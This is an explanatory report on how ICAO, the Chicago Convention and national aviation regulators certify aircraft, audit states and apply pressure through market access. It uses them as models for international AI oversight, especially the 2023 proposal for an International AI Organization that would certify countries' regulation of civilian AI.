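# Aviation certification, ICAO and incident reporting as models for international AI oversight

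## How civil aviation safety is organised

Each country's aviation authority decides which aircraft, airlines and pilots may fly. Under an international treaty, the Chicago Convention, countries must accept one another's decisions if those decisions meet common minimum standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency in Montréal with 193 member states, writes the standards and audits how well each state oversees its own aviation. In 2025, airlines carried about 5 billion passengers on 38 million scheduled flights, with four fatal accidents, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*.

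People who want international rules for artificial intelligence often start from aviation's safety record. Aircraft and AI systems both cross borders, private companies build both, and a failure in either could kill many people at once. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) says that the acronyms of existing international bodies, including ICAO, began to appear regularly in AI policy debates in 2023. Much of that debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Laws often define them by the amount of computing used in training, because a developer can measure that before anyone has tested what the model can do. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations.

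The proposals borrow mainly from three parts of the aviation system:

- **Audits of states.** An international body would check how well each country regulates AI, as ICAO checks how well each country regulates flying.
- **Certification of designs.** A developer would have to satisfy a regulator that a model is safe before releasing it, as a manufacturer must with a new airliner.
- **Protected reporting.** People who report honest mistakes and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) would be safe from punishment, so that others could learn from what happened.

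### From the drawing board to a foreign airport

Suppose an Indian airline buys a Boeing 787 and flies it to London. Boeing designs the aircraft in the United States, so the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), examines the design and issues a type certificate if it meets the safety requirements. The certificate covers only the design, so the FAA also has to approve the factory, checking that Boeing can consistently build aircraft that match the approved design.

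The aircraft then goes to India, and responsibility for it moves there too. Under the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), known as the Chicago Convention, an aircraft has the nationality of the state that registers it, and only one state can register it at a time. India's regulator has to accept the American finding about the design, and it can recheck as much of the FAA's work as it thinks necessary. It then issues a certificate of airworthiness for this aircraft. The airline needs its own certificate, covering matters such as maintenance, training and operating procedures, and each pilot needs a licence.

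When the aircraft lands in London, British officials may inspect it and its papers, including the airworthiness certificate and the crew's licences. They do not repeat the assessment, because Article 33 of the convention obliges Britain to recognise the Indian documents, provided that India's requirements are "equal to or above the minimum standards" that ICAO sets. If an aircraft fell short of an international airworthiness standard when its home state certified it, the certificate must list every shortcoming, and the aircraft may enter another state only with that state's permission. The airline also needs Britain's permission to run a scheduled service.

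Much of the system's force comes from commercial pressure. A country that wants its airlines to fly abroad needs other countries to trust its certificates, so it has a reason to keep its rules up to the minimum standard. If it falls behind, other states can stop accepting its certificates without a central authority having to punish it.

If the aircraft crashed in Britain, Britain would have to open an inquiry, and India could send observers and would receive the findings. The convention covers this only briefly. A later annex lets the country that designed the aircraft take part in the investigation, and it requires states to keep their accident investigators independent of the aviation regulator. They need to be independent because the regulator approved the design, the airline and the crew, and an inquiry may find that it should not have. In the United States, the National Transportation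 Safety Board investigates and makes recommendations, while the FAA decides whether to change the rules.

Most things that go wrong in aviation hurt nobody and never lead to an accident investigation. For example, a crew may misread an altitude, or a mechanic may find a part fitted backwards. Regulators and airlines learn about many of these events only because staff report them, often through schemes that protect the person reporting.

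### What ICAO does, and what it leaves to states

The Second World War sped up the development of the aeroplane and created a large network of passenger and freight routes, but turning that network to civilian use raised political and technical problems that no country could settle alone. The United States invited 55 states to a conference in Chicago. According to ICAO, 54 attended, and 52 had signed the resulting convention by the time the conference closed on 7 December 1944. ICAO formally came into being on 4 April 1947, after enough states had ratified the convention.

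Safety was only one of the signatories' aims. The first article of the convention recognises each state's "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its airspace. ICAO's listed aims include promoting safe flight, preventing wasteful competition and giving every state a fair opportunity to operate international airlines. The convention does not cover military, customs or police aircraft.

Each member state has one vote in ICAO's Assembly, which meets at least every three years. The Assembly approves the budget and elects the Council, ICAO's permanent governing body. Council seats go to the states most important in air transport, to those that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and to enough others to represent every major region. The most recently elected Council includes both the United States and China (Thome, 2026, *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council*).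 An Air Navigation Commission, made up of experts nominated by states and appointed by the Council, handles the technical work.

The Council mainly produces standards and recommended practices, which states either put into national law or declare that they depart from. ICAO counts more than 12,000 of them in 19 annexes to the convention. A group of experts drafts a new standard and the Commission reviews it. According to ICAO, states and industry then comment, and the Commission revises the draft before it goes to the Council. The Council needs a two-thirds vote to adopt the standard, according to Poland's Civil Aviation Authority. The process usually takes about two years.

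Changing the convention itself is far slower. In October 2016 states signed amendments to enlarge the Council from 36 members to 40 and the Commission from 19 to 21. Each amendment needed 128 ratifications, and ICAO received the last of them, from Ecuador, on 12 June 2026, nearly ten years later. The drafters of 1944 had put the technical detail into annexes, which the Council could revise without a new round of ratification. The system could hardly have kept up with jet aircraft otherwise. But even the two years it takes to revise an annex is a long time for AI, where the leading developers release new models several times a year.

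ICAO standards are also not strictly binding. Under Article 38, a state may depart from a standard if it finds compliance impracticable or thinks a different practice is necessary. It must immediately notify ICAO of the difference, and the Council must then tell all the other states. When the Council amends a standard, states that do not intend to follow the amendment have sixty days to give notice. This lets states see where others' practices differ from the standards, at least when those states report their differences candidly. ICAO describes interpreting and implementing its standards as "a sovereign regulatory responsibility" of the states.

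ICAO does not certify aircraft, airlines or pilots. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that its audits assess states' capacity to oversee aviation and do not cover airlines, airports or other operators. ICAO also keeps no blacklist of dangerous airlines. Its *Questions on Air Operator* explains that it does not assess operators and holds no specific information about their safety, although some states make and publish such assessments. The states concerned decide whether to restrict flights, even over a war zone. In *ICAO*, a profile on the recruitment site Impactpool, the agency describes itself as "not an international aviation regulator" and adds that it cannot close a country's airspace or shut down routes.

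When a state breaks the convention, the Council must report this to the other member states, and to the Assembly if the state does not act within a reasonable time. Any real pressure on the state then comes from other governments.

An AI body modelled on ICAO would agree standards, check whether governments were enforcing them, and leave those governments to regulate the companies. Calls for an "ICAO for AI" are often unclear about this. An international body that tested frontier models, licensed their developers or ordered a dangerous system offline would be doing the FAA's work worldwide, which no organisation does for aircraft. The ICAO model is more modest and probably easier for states to accept, but it depends on capable national regulators already being in place.

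Microsoft distinguishes the levels of governance more clearly than most. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and finance, it describes industry standards, domestic regulation and international governance as three connected layers, with ICAO as an example of a body that sets global standards. It also argues that asking which functions AI governance needs is more useful than asking which institution it should copy. Microsoft has a commercial stake in the answer, because it sells in nearly every country and benefits from compatible rules, but the distinction between levels is still sound.

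### The safety record and what explains it

Flying on a scheduled airline is very safe, but the figures for any single year need careful interpretation. ICAO's recent counts cover scheduled commercial flights, and the 2025 figures are for aeroplanes with a maximum take-off mass above 5,700 kilograms. The 2023 figures come from ICAO (2025).

| Year | Accidents | Accidents per million departures | Deaths |
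|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 66 | 1.87 | 72 |
| 2024 | 95 | 2.56 | 296 |
| 2025 | 85 | 2.2 | 387 |

Between 2024 and 2025, the number of fatal accidents fell from ten to four and the fatal accident rate fell from 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures, but deaths rose to 387. The Flight Safety Foundation attributes 260 of them to the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 that lost power after taking off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025. With so few fatal accidents, one more or one fewer can reverse the apparent trend.

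The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, keeps a separate count. According to Airways, it recorded 51 accidents in 2025, or 1.32 per million flights. Eight of them were fatal, killing 394 people on board. The accident rate was lower than in 2024 but slightly higher than IATA's five-year average of 1.27. The two organisations count different sets of events, so it is safer to compare each count with its own earlier years than with the other. Neither series shows a clear improvement over the last few years.

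A passenger's risk of dying on an airline flight has fallen greatly since the 1960s and 1970s, although airlines now carry many more people. Accident figures were worse in 2024 than in 2023, but ICAO noted that they were still lower than before the pandemic.

It is hard to say how much of that is due to regulation. Jet engines proved much more reliable than the piston engines they replaced. Radar let controllers see aircraft they had previously tracked by radio reports, and simulators let pilots practise emergencies too dangerous to rehearse in the air. Manufacturers and airlines also had commercial reasons to invest in safety, because a crash destroys an expensive aircraft and frightens customers away. ICAO itself credits the modern air transport network to both its standards and the technological progress of operators and manufacturers. Its advice on the deadliest kinds of accident also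 combines technology with other measures. For instance, to stop crews from flying a working aircraft into the ground, ICAO recommends attention to terrain-awareness technology, operational safeguards and the crew's awareness of where they are.

The effects of technology and regulation on aviation safety are hard to separate. For example, engineers had developed a device that warned pilots when they were too close to the ground, and a few airlines had begun to install it, before a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia in December 1974. The FAA then ordered large American airliners to carry the device. Industry invented it, but the rule extended it to airlines that would rather not have paid for it. Nobody can know how many aircraft would have carried it without the rule.

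Aviation's safety record is good evidence that a heavily regulated industry can become extremely safe. It is weaker evidence that the same institutions would make another technology safe, particularly one whose failures engineers cannot yet explain as well as they can explain aircraft failures. Aviation itself faces a version of this problem. Hinata-Yamaguchi (2025), in *Do You Know What's in Your Skies?*, notes that civil aviation has long been seen as a model of international cooperation, but that drones and autonomous aircraft are now testing it. One difficulty he lists is how to certify software that could change its behaviour as it learns, under a system built around hardware that changes little from year to year.

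## How ICAO audits states and how other states act on the results

### Why states need to check one another

Three articles of the Chicago Convention determine whether one country's certificates are valid in another. In Article 37, states promise to make their aviation rules as uniform as practicable, and ICAO adopts standards to help them do so. The original treaty text, published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1953), lists eleven subjects for standards, including airworthiness, pilot licences, log books and weather information, and lets ICAO add others. A standard adopted by ICAO's Council takes effect unless a majority of member states object.

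Article 38 allows a state to depart from an ICAO standard if it notifies ICAO. Other states may still refuse to recognise its certificates, because Article 33 requires them to recognise only those that meet the minimum standards. For example, if a country licensed airline pilots with less training than the standard requires, it would still have to write the shortfall on each licence after notifying ICAO, and those pilots could fly into another country only with that country's permission. David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz, who wrote the ICAO chapter in Microsoft's collection, think this gives states a practical reason to return to the standard eventually.

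The convention does not specify how one country can check whether another's requirements meet the standard. Countries' notifications of where their rules differ from ICAO standards help only if they are complete, and many are not. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, found that just over 60 per cent of audited states had an effective system for identifying their differences and notifying ICAO. About 80 per cent had trouble identifying the significant differences and publishing them in the official handbook that pilots and airlines use. A country can also copy every ICAO standard into its law and still fail to inspect its airlines.

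For decades, states mostly relied on one another's assurances about aviation safety. The United States stopped doing so in 1992, when the FAA began assessing foreign aviation authorities itself. ICAO started its own audits in 1999.

### How an audit becomes a score

ICAO launched the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme after accidents rose during the late 1980s and 1990s, a trend it expected to worsen as traffic grew. Auditors first looked at personnel licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. In 2005 they added accident investigation, air navigation services and airports. Since 2013 ICAO has monitored states continuously through an online system. ICAO chooses which states to visit based partly on their past results, how much flying they oversee and their progress in fixing known problems.

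By the end of 2024 ICAO had audited 187 of its 193 members. It had never audited Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu or Yemen, and it had audited Afghanistan and Iraq only by reviewing their documents.

According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions about USOAP*, the programme assesses whether a state has "effectively and consistently implemented" eight critical elements of safety oversight. The table uses ICAO figures to show the average score for each element across 159 states.

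| Critical element | What the state needs | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary legislation | An aviation law that gives inspectors access to companies and records | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| Operating regulations | Detailed rules that match ICAO's annexes | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| State system | An authority with enough staff and money | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| Technical personnel | Minimum qualifications and training for inspectors | 48.5 | 63.2 |
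| Guidance and tools | Manuals, equipment and safety information | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| Licensing and certification | Checks before anyone receives an approval | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| Surveillance | Continuing inspections of those who hold approvals | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| Resolution of safety issues | Action to fix problems, including penalties | 55.1 | 57.1 |

Auditors measure the elements using a list of protocol questions, which had 790 questions in the edition ICAO used from 2022 to 2024. Each question belongs to one critical element and one of eight technical areas, such as airworthiness or accident investigation. The auditors mark each question satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable. For instance, a country that builds no aircraft can skip the questions about aircraft design.

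The state has to supply the evidence. If ICAO cannot get enough evidence to establish compliance, it issues a finding and marks the question "not satisfactory". ICAO changes the mark only after verifying that the state has corrected every deficiency in the finding.

ICAO then calculates the state's effective implementation score:

Effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

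A country that satisfied 490 of 700 applicable questions would score 70 per cent. Every question counts equally, so a gap in the procedure for amending regulations can lower the score as much as a gap in the inspection of airlines. ICAO partly makes up for this with two extra scores. One covers only the questions with a significant effect on operational safety, and the other covers only licensing, surveillance and the resolution of safety issues.

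ICAO treats some urgent problems separately from a state's average score. It raises a significant safety concern when a state lets an airline or other organisation keep an approval without meeting the minimum requirements for it, and this creates an immediate risk to international flights. The concern is about the state's oversight and, according to ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, does not necessarily indicate a particular deficiency in an airline or air traffic service.

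Anyone can look up a state's latest scores by technical area on that site and compare them with the global averages or other states' scores. The published audit results also include significant safety concerns, but ICAO restricts access to the online system that holds the working documents.

### What the scores show

ICAO reports that the global average reached 69 per cent in 2025. South Africa received a preliminary 95.12 per cent in April 2026, which ranked it eighth in the world, according to the lawyers Nagiah, Geldenhuys and Laher. The weakest results come from countries that have written the rules but do not enforce them. States in Western and Central Africa averaged 83 per cent for primary legislation in 2024 but 36 per cent for resolving safety issues. In ICAO's European and North Atlantic region, the same two averages were 85 and 70 per cent.

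Most of the progress since 2014 has also been in laws, staffing and guidance. The first five elements in the table rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points, while licensing, surveillance and the resolution of safety issues rose by 3.7. Governments seem to find it easier to pass a regulation than to keep inspecting the companies it applies to.

Staffing explains much of this. ICAO found that 45 per cent of states do not ensure that their aviation or accident investigation authorities can attract and keep enough qualified technical staff, who can often earn more in industry. A similar share had not fully set up a programme for checking that airlines keep following the rules. About 40 per cent had no procedure for escalating penalties, such as fines or suspensions, when an airline failed to fix a problem in time. An AI regulator would also struggle to hire experts, probably more so given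 what AI companies pay.

Accident investigation has the lowest average of the eight technical areas, at 56 per cent. Only 44 per cent of states have an independent investigation authority, although ICAO's standards require one.

Small countries can delegate some of the work to a regional organisation, but they remain responsible for the result and still need staff who can deal with that organisation. ICAO offers to assess these organisations for a fee. In October 2024 it completed the first assessment under its revised scheme, of the East African Community's agency.

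The scores can also be old. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports that the programme carried out 20 activities in 2025, while 7 others were postponed. At that pace, ICAO would need almost ten years to reach every member once. The 2025 work produced 2,862 new findings, and ICAO closed 985. Serkan Simitcioglu, who took over ICAO's monitoring of states in 2026, sees a need to consider time limits on old audit results, but ICAO has not decided to adopt them. A group of experts from national regulators and regional bodies is reviewing the programme's methods and plans to meet until May 2027.

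A recent score may also be hard to interpret because it may come from a follow-up mission, which examines evidence that a state has fixed known problems but does not search for new ones. Nigeria scored 70.12 per cent in a 2023 audit, and in April 2026 an ICAO team returned to check what it had corrected, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). The score then rose to 91.45 per cent, as Logistafrica's *Nigeria* reports. South Africa's 95.12 per cent came from the same kind of mission, after a full audit in 2023 had given it 91.23 per cent.

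Full audits sometimes find that a state's results have worsened. ICAO compared the last two results for each state it had audited more than once between 2014 and 2024. The score rose in 50 cases, by an average of about 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of about 15. The overall gain was 4.9 points. ICAO treats this as a sign that its programme improves oversight, and it may be right. But 44 per cent of the scores fell, and ICAO had no comparison group of unaudited states. Some states with unusually poor results would probably have improved anyway.

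It is harder still to show that audits prevent accidents. ICAO applied the lowest fatal accident rate from 1975 to 1999 to later years' traffic and compared the projected number of fatal accidents with the actual number. The actual number fell well below the projection after 1999, when the audits began, but ICAO acknowledges that better technology would also have produced a gap. A more convincing study would compare accident rates in countries ICAO audited early with those in countries it audited later, adjusting for differences in fleets and traffic. ICAO's analysis does not do this, so it does not establish the size of the programme's effect.

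ICAO has added audit questions, for use from August 2026, about how states oversee the safety management systems of airlines and other companies. It trained more than 110 auditors to ask whether a process makes a difference in practice or merely exists on paper.

### How other states apply the pressure

A poor score carries no automatic penalty. ICAO can publish the score, press the state for a plan to correct the problems and offer help, but only other governments can impose a penalty.

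The FAA puts a country in Category 1 if its aviation authority meets ICAO standards and in Category 2 if it does not. The FAA bases this on its own assessments, so a country can get a respectable score in an ICAO audit and still be put in Category 2.

The European Union concentrates on airlines. It bans those it considers seriously unsafe from flying to or within the EU and names them on its Air Safety List. If the European Commission does not trust a country's regulator, it can list every airline that the country has certified. According to Microsoft's chapter, the EU asks countries to audit themselves against ICAO standards, whereas the FAA sends its own assessors.

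In May 2021, after an audit, the FAA concluded that Mexico was not complying with ICAO standards and downgraded it from Category 1 to Category 2. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican airlines' flights under their own flight codes, a practice known as codesharing.

The restrictions lasted more than two years. During that time the FAA gave Mexico's aviation authority expertise and technical assistance, and in September 2023 it restored the country to Category 1. Mexican airlines could then open new routes to the United States, and American airlines could resume marketing Mexican flights.

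The FAA's downgrade let Mexican airlines keep flying existing routes, such as Mexico City to Los Angeles, but limited their growth. This penalized the airlines even though the FAA had faulted their regulator and not them. That probably helped, because it gave a large industry a reason to press its own government for a better regulator. The FAA also had to accept some harm to American airlines that had Mexican partners.

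Mexico's return to Category 1 is good evidence that a downgrade can get a government to repair its oversight, but it does not show that Mexican flights became safer. The repair may not last, since the FAA had already downgraded Mexico for several months in 2010.

The pressure was strong because the United States is the world's largest market for air services. A small country has the same legal right to reject certificates that fall short of the standards, but it would mostly isolate itself if it turned away American aircraft. Proposals to copy this system for AI, such as the International AI Organization (IAIO) that a group of researchers proposed in 2023 to certify countries' oversight of civilian AI, would also depend on governments with large markets to shut out countries that failed. The United States and China have large markets and the leading AI developers, so other countries would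 find it hardest to put pressure on the two governments whose oversight matters most.

### When a government breaks the rules on purpose

Audits and downgrades work best on governments that want to meet the standards but lack the money, staff or attention to do so, and have much less effect on governments that have decided to break the rules.

If states disagree about what the convention requires and cannot settle the disagreement by negotiation, any of them can ask the Council to decide. Council members that are parties to the dispute cannot vote on it. The losing state can appeal to an arbitral tribunal or to the International Court of Justice. If the Council decides that an airline is not conforming to a final decision, Article 87 requires every member state to keep that airline out of its airspace. Article 88 requires the Assembly to suspend the voting power of any state in default.

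ICAO cannot fine a government or seize an aircraft. States bring few disputes to its Council, which rules on even fewer. Heffernan and Schwartz attribute this to bilateral air services agreements, which usually offer a faster way to settle disputes. Some governments file a case mainly to put more pressure on the other side.

Three cases since 2021 have tested these powers.

On 23 May 2021, a Ryanair aircraft was crossing Belarus on its way from Athens to Vilnius when controllers falsely told the crew there was a bomb on board. The aircraft landed in Minsk, where the authorities arrested the opposition journalist Roman Protasevich and his companion, Sofia Sapega. A false bomb threat does not meet either condition under which Article 3 bis of the convention, in ICAO's amended text, lets a state order a civil aircraft to land. The aircraft must be flying without authority, or there must be reasonable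 grounds to conclude that someone is using it for a purpose inconsistent with the convention's aims.

The Council ordered an investigation. In its first report, in January 2022, ICAO found that the threat was deliberately false but could not establish who was responsible. The investigators then obtained evidence from a Minsk air traffic controller who had left the country, and in their second report they blamed senior Belarusian officials. The Council condemned Belarus in July 2022. ICAO had established what happened, but it could not force Belarus to hand over evidence or release the two passengers. The EU acted much faster, closing its airspace and airports to Belarusian airlines twelve days after the diversion.

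After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, sanctions required Western leasing companies to end their contracts with Russian airlines. Hundreds of leased aircraft stayed in Russia. In March, Russia passed a law allowing airlines to register these aircraft there. Many were still registered in other countries, chiefly Bermuda and Ireland, and the Chicago Convention forbids registering an aircraft in two states at once.

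In April 2022 the EU added 21 Russian airlines to its Air Safety List, and the FAA moved Russia to Category 2. In June ICAO raised a significant safety concern about Russia, and that autumn Russia failed to win enough votes to keep its seat on the ICAO Council. These measures made it harder to fly the aircraft abroad but did not return them to their owners, who recovered part of their losses through insurance claims and settlements. An aircraft that stays inside Russia does not need another country to recognise its papers. An AI agreement based on mutual recognition would have the same gap if a government wanted to use a dangerous system only at home.

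Under Article 89, the convention also does not limit the freedom of action of states affected by a war, whether they are fighting or neutral. A state can claim the same freedom by declaring a national emergency and notifying the Council.

**Russia and flight MH17.** On 17 July 2014 a Russian-made missile brought down a Malaysia Airlines aircraft over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. In March 2022 Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia to the ICAO Council, alleging a breach of Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. ICAO's Assembly adopted the article in 1984, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and it came into force in 1998.

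On 12 May 2025 the Council found that Russia had breached the article, its first ruling on the merits of a dispute between member states. Russia rejected the finding and appealed to the International Court of Justice that September. Under Article 86, the appeal suspends the Council's decision until the court rules. If Russia loses and still refuses to comply, the penalty under the convention is suspension of its vote at ICAO.

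## The 2023 proposal to certify countries for AI oversight

In August 2023, twelve researchers proposed overseeing AI developers in much the way ICAO oversees aviation. Most of them worked at universities and research institutes, and two worked at Microsoft. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) suggested that states create an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify countries that regulate AI adequately. Certified countries would refuse to import AI, or products made with it, from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries advanced chips. The researchers call this jurisdictional certification because the certificate goes to a country rather than to a company or a model.

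### Why countries, and why only civilian AI

An AI model is a file that someone can copy or steal, and people anywhere can use it over the internet. A country therefore cannot protect itself by regulating only its own developers. Governments may also loosen their rules to help their companies compete, which pressures other governments to do the same. Trager and colleagues want a common minimum for threats to public safety, but not identical laws in every country, since countries disagree about matters such as privacy.

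An international body could instead inspect developers directly, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. The main objection in the proposal is that inspectors would probably have to learn how the leading companies build their models, which could spread the technology to rival states. Under the proposal, national regulators deal with the companies and the IAIO deals with the regulators. National regulators could also act faster than the IAEA, which has to refer serious violations to the UN Security Council.

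Under this arrangement, the IAIO would have to judge a regulator without seeing most of what the regulator sees. If a regulator approved a dangerous model after a superficial test, an audit of its laws, staff and procedures might not reveal it. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, as saying that an inspection sign in a lift would be less credible if the building's owner had done the inspection. The same doubt applies to a government overseeing a company that it regards as a national asset. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could track who owns AI chips and where they are, which would give its auditors some evidence independent of the regulator.

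The proposal covers all AI except systems built "under the direct authority of the state" for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. Trager and colleagues thought companies were ahead of governments and would probably create the serious risks first. In 2022, American companies invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion. Governments were already discussing rules for civilian AI, whereas arms control is slow and often fails. Trager and colleagues also hoped that methods for monitoring civilian AI could later help with military agreements.

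The Chicago Convention also leaves out military aircraft, but a fighter jet and an airliner are different machines, while the same language model can help an office worker and an intelligence analyst. If a company builds a model for general sale and an army later buys it, the IAIO's standards would still cover its development. But a government could avoid these standards by building the model itself or taking over a company's project. Trager and colleagues leave that problem to separate agreements, so their plan would do least about the governments most able to build dangerous systems themselves.

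### What a certified country would need

The IAIO would write its standards with national regulators, companies and academics. Its auditors would then check whether a country had put the standards into law and whether the country's regulator could enforce them.

The proposal describes a licensing system as one possible standard. A developer would need a licence for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing, for example 10²⁴ operations. Before training began, the developer would tell the regulator about its data, hardware and training methods, and the developer or a third-party assessor would evaluate the risks. The regulator would need the technical means to check that training had taken place on the declared hardware, and would also regulate access to the finished model and require protection against theft.

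The company would also need a licence, which would depend on its security and its record of following the rules. Any data centre above a certain size, for example 1,000 advanced chips, would need one too. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. They would have to account for the chips they bought and report customers who were training frontier models. These reports would help a regulator notice developers splitting their training between several data centres to stay below the threshold.

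The two example thresholds fit together fairly well. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, can sustain roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in training, so a data centre with 1,000 of them would reach the model threshold in about a month:

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

The model threshold is a hundredth of the one California later chose and a tenth of the EU's, so it would cover many more models than either law does. Trager and colleagues expected the threshold to change as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing power. Regulators might need information that developers keep secret to set it correctly, but they could estimate how quickly training is becoming more efficient by comparing models' test scores with the computing power used to train them.

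Many countries could not afford such a regulator, so the IAIO would offer to monitor companies on a government's behalf, leaving that government to impose any penalties. ICAO organises more limited help. For instance, after an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff.

The authors are less definite about who would run the IAIO. ICAO is a UN agency, but they doubt that a UN agency would suit AI, because the most powerful states' interests conflict more in AI than in aviation. They also consider an independent non-profit, like the one that manages internet domain names, and a partnership between governments and private organisations. They suggest reserving some board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. These seats would pass to other countries as they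 caught up.

The proposal would not require a treaty. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the longer report, that a few major countries could start the organisation and let others join. The full report recommends settling the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit, and notes that governments negotiated the Chicago Convention in about a month. But the Soviet Union stayed away from the Chicago conference and joined ICAO only in 1970. The other countries could wait because few Soviet aircraft flew to the West, whereas an AI organisation without China would be missing one of the countries it most needed to cover.

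### How certified countries would apply the pressure

The IAIO could not punish anyone. Certified countries would do so through their trade laws.

Under the proposal, states would refuse to import goods "whose supply chains embody AI" from uncertified countries. This covers much more than the sale of models, because any AI used to develop a product must have been trained in a certified country. A car with no AI in it could break this rule if engineers had used a model trained in an uncertified country to design the brakes.

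Certified countries could refuse to export AI chips and other inputs to uncertified ones. The proposal cites existing groups of states that coordinate export controls on missile technology and on materials for chemical and biological weapons. Members of these groups tell each other about sales they have refused, so that a buyer cannot simply go to another member.

A certificate would not guarantee access to chips, because governments also restrict exports for other reasons. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) mentions American, Japanese and Dutch controls that were already keeping some chips and chipmaking equipment from China. China could pass an IAIO audit and still be refused chips, so it would have less reason to submit to one.

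*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack 2024) describes two versions of enforcement. In the basic version, each country chooses whether to restrict trade. In the strong version, a country must put the restrictions into its own law before the IAIO will certify it.

The strong version is meant to solve a common problem with international agreements. A country that punishes a rule-breaker loses trade, so every country would prefer to leave the punishment to others. If enforcement is a condition of certification, a country that keeps trading with the rule-breaker risks losing its own certificate. Enforcement would then be the default unless governments acted together to stop it.

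This would work only if the IAIO were willing to withdraw a certificate from an important member that failed to enforce the rules. The paper acknowledges that the strong version would be harder to launch, and warns that if one or two large markets left, others might follow until at most the voluntary version remained.

Besides ICAO, the 2023 proposal draws on the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering.

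| Organisation | What it does | What the IAIO would borrow |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Audits how states oversee aviation, while other states decide whose airlines to admit | Audits of countries, with access to markets as the incentive |
| IMO | Audits how states oversee shipping, while ports can detain ships or turn them away | Enforcement rules written into national law |
| FATF | Assesses countries' controls on money laundering and publicly lists those with weak ones | Checks on whether the rules work in practice, and a start without a treaty |

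In some ways the IAIO would be stricter than ICAO. ICAO publishes scores and lets other governments decide which are too low, but the IAIO would have to pass or fail each country. Aviation restrictions also apply only to airlines and aircraft, whereas the IAIO's import rule would cover other goods with AI from uncertified countries in their supply chains. The aviation equivalent would be to reject a shipment of phones because some of the parts had flown on an airline from a poorly regulated country. Shipping offers a closer precedent, since a ship from a compliant country can face extra inspections and delays if it has used a non-compliant country's ports.

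Trager and colleagues cite a fall in civil aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers, as evidence that such systems work. This is weak evidence for certifying countries, because most of that period came before ICAO's audits began. Their FATF figures are more relevant. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. Like Mexico's aviation downgrade, this rise suggests that outside pressure can make governments change their rules. Trager and colleagues note that it is much harder to measure whether money laundering fell.

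### A hypothetical failed audit

Suppose a country called Norland has a successful AI developer. Norland, Germany, Japan and the United States all hold IAIO certificates under the strong version of the plan. Norland has copied the standards into its law, but its regulator has only eight technical staff and has never checked whether a developer trained a model on the hardware it declared. After an audit, the IAIO withdraws Norland's certificate.

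The developer sells access to its language model over the internet. Its customers in Germany, Japan and the United States now have to stop using it, even if the company followed every rule. It can still sell to customers in Norland and other uncertified countries, and the chips it already owns still work. It could also train its next model in a certified country, and Norland might then lose the company altogether.

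**A foreign manufacturer** is affected too. A German company makes hospital scanners that use the Norland model to draft reports for doctors. Germany is still certified, but Japan has to refuse the scanners because they contain the model. The company must replace the model and test the scanner again, and may need new approval from medical regulators. The import rule could still apply if the company's engineers had used the model only to help write the scanner's software, but Japanese customs officers would probably never know about that use unless the company told them.

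A chip exporter in the United States has to stop shipping to Norland's data centres and loses those sales. But Norland may struggle to find another supplier, because only a few countries make the most advanced chips.

All three companies now have a reason to press Norland's government to fix the problem. The government could hire more engineers, or ask the IAIO to monitor the developer while it built up its own regulator. Under the basic version of the plan, Japan might decide it needed the scanners and keep buying them, which would weaken the pressure on Norland.

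Trager and colleagues leave open how long Norland would have to correct its failings before the bans began, and whether the bans would cover models trained while its certificate was still valid. These details would matter a great deal to the German company, which might need a year or more to replace part of a medical device.

### Could countries enforce the bans?

The scanner example shows how hard it would be to trace AI through a supply chain. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further. But they point out that forestry certifiers already trace wood through each company that handles it, and that new technical standards can record where a digital file came from.

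Neither comparison solves the problem. Wood has to pass physically from one company to the next, and a photograph may carry a record of the software that produced it, but a finished brake disc contains no trace of the model that helped design it. Running a model also takes far less computing than training one, so a company with a copy could use it privately on its own machines. An import ban would probably work for AI services sold openly and for large manufacturers willing to sign declarations about their suppliers. It would work badly against companies that wanted to hide what they used.

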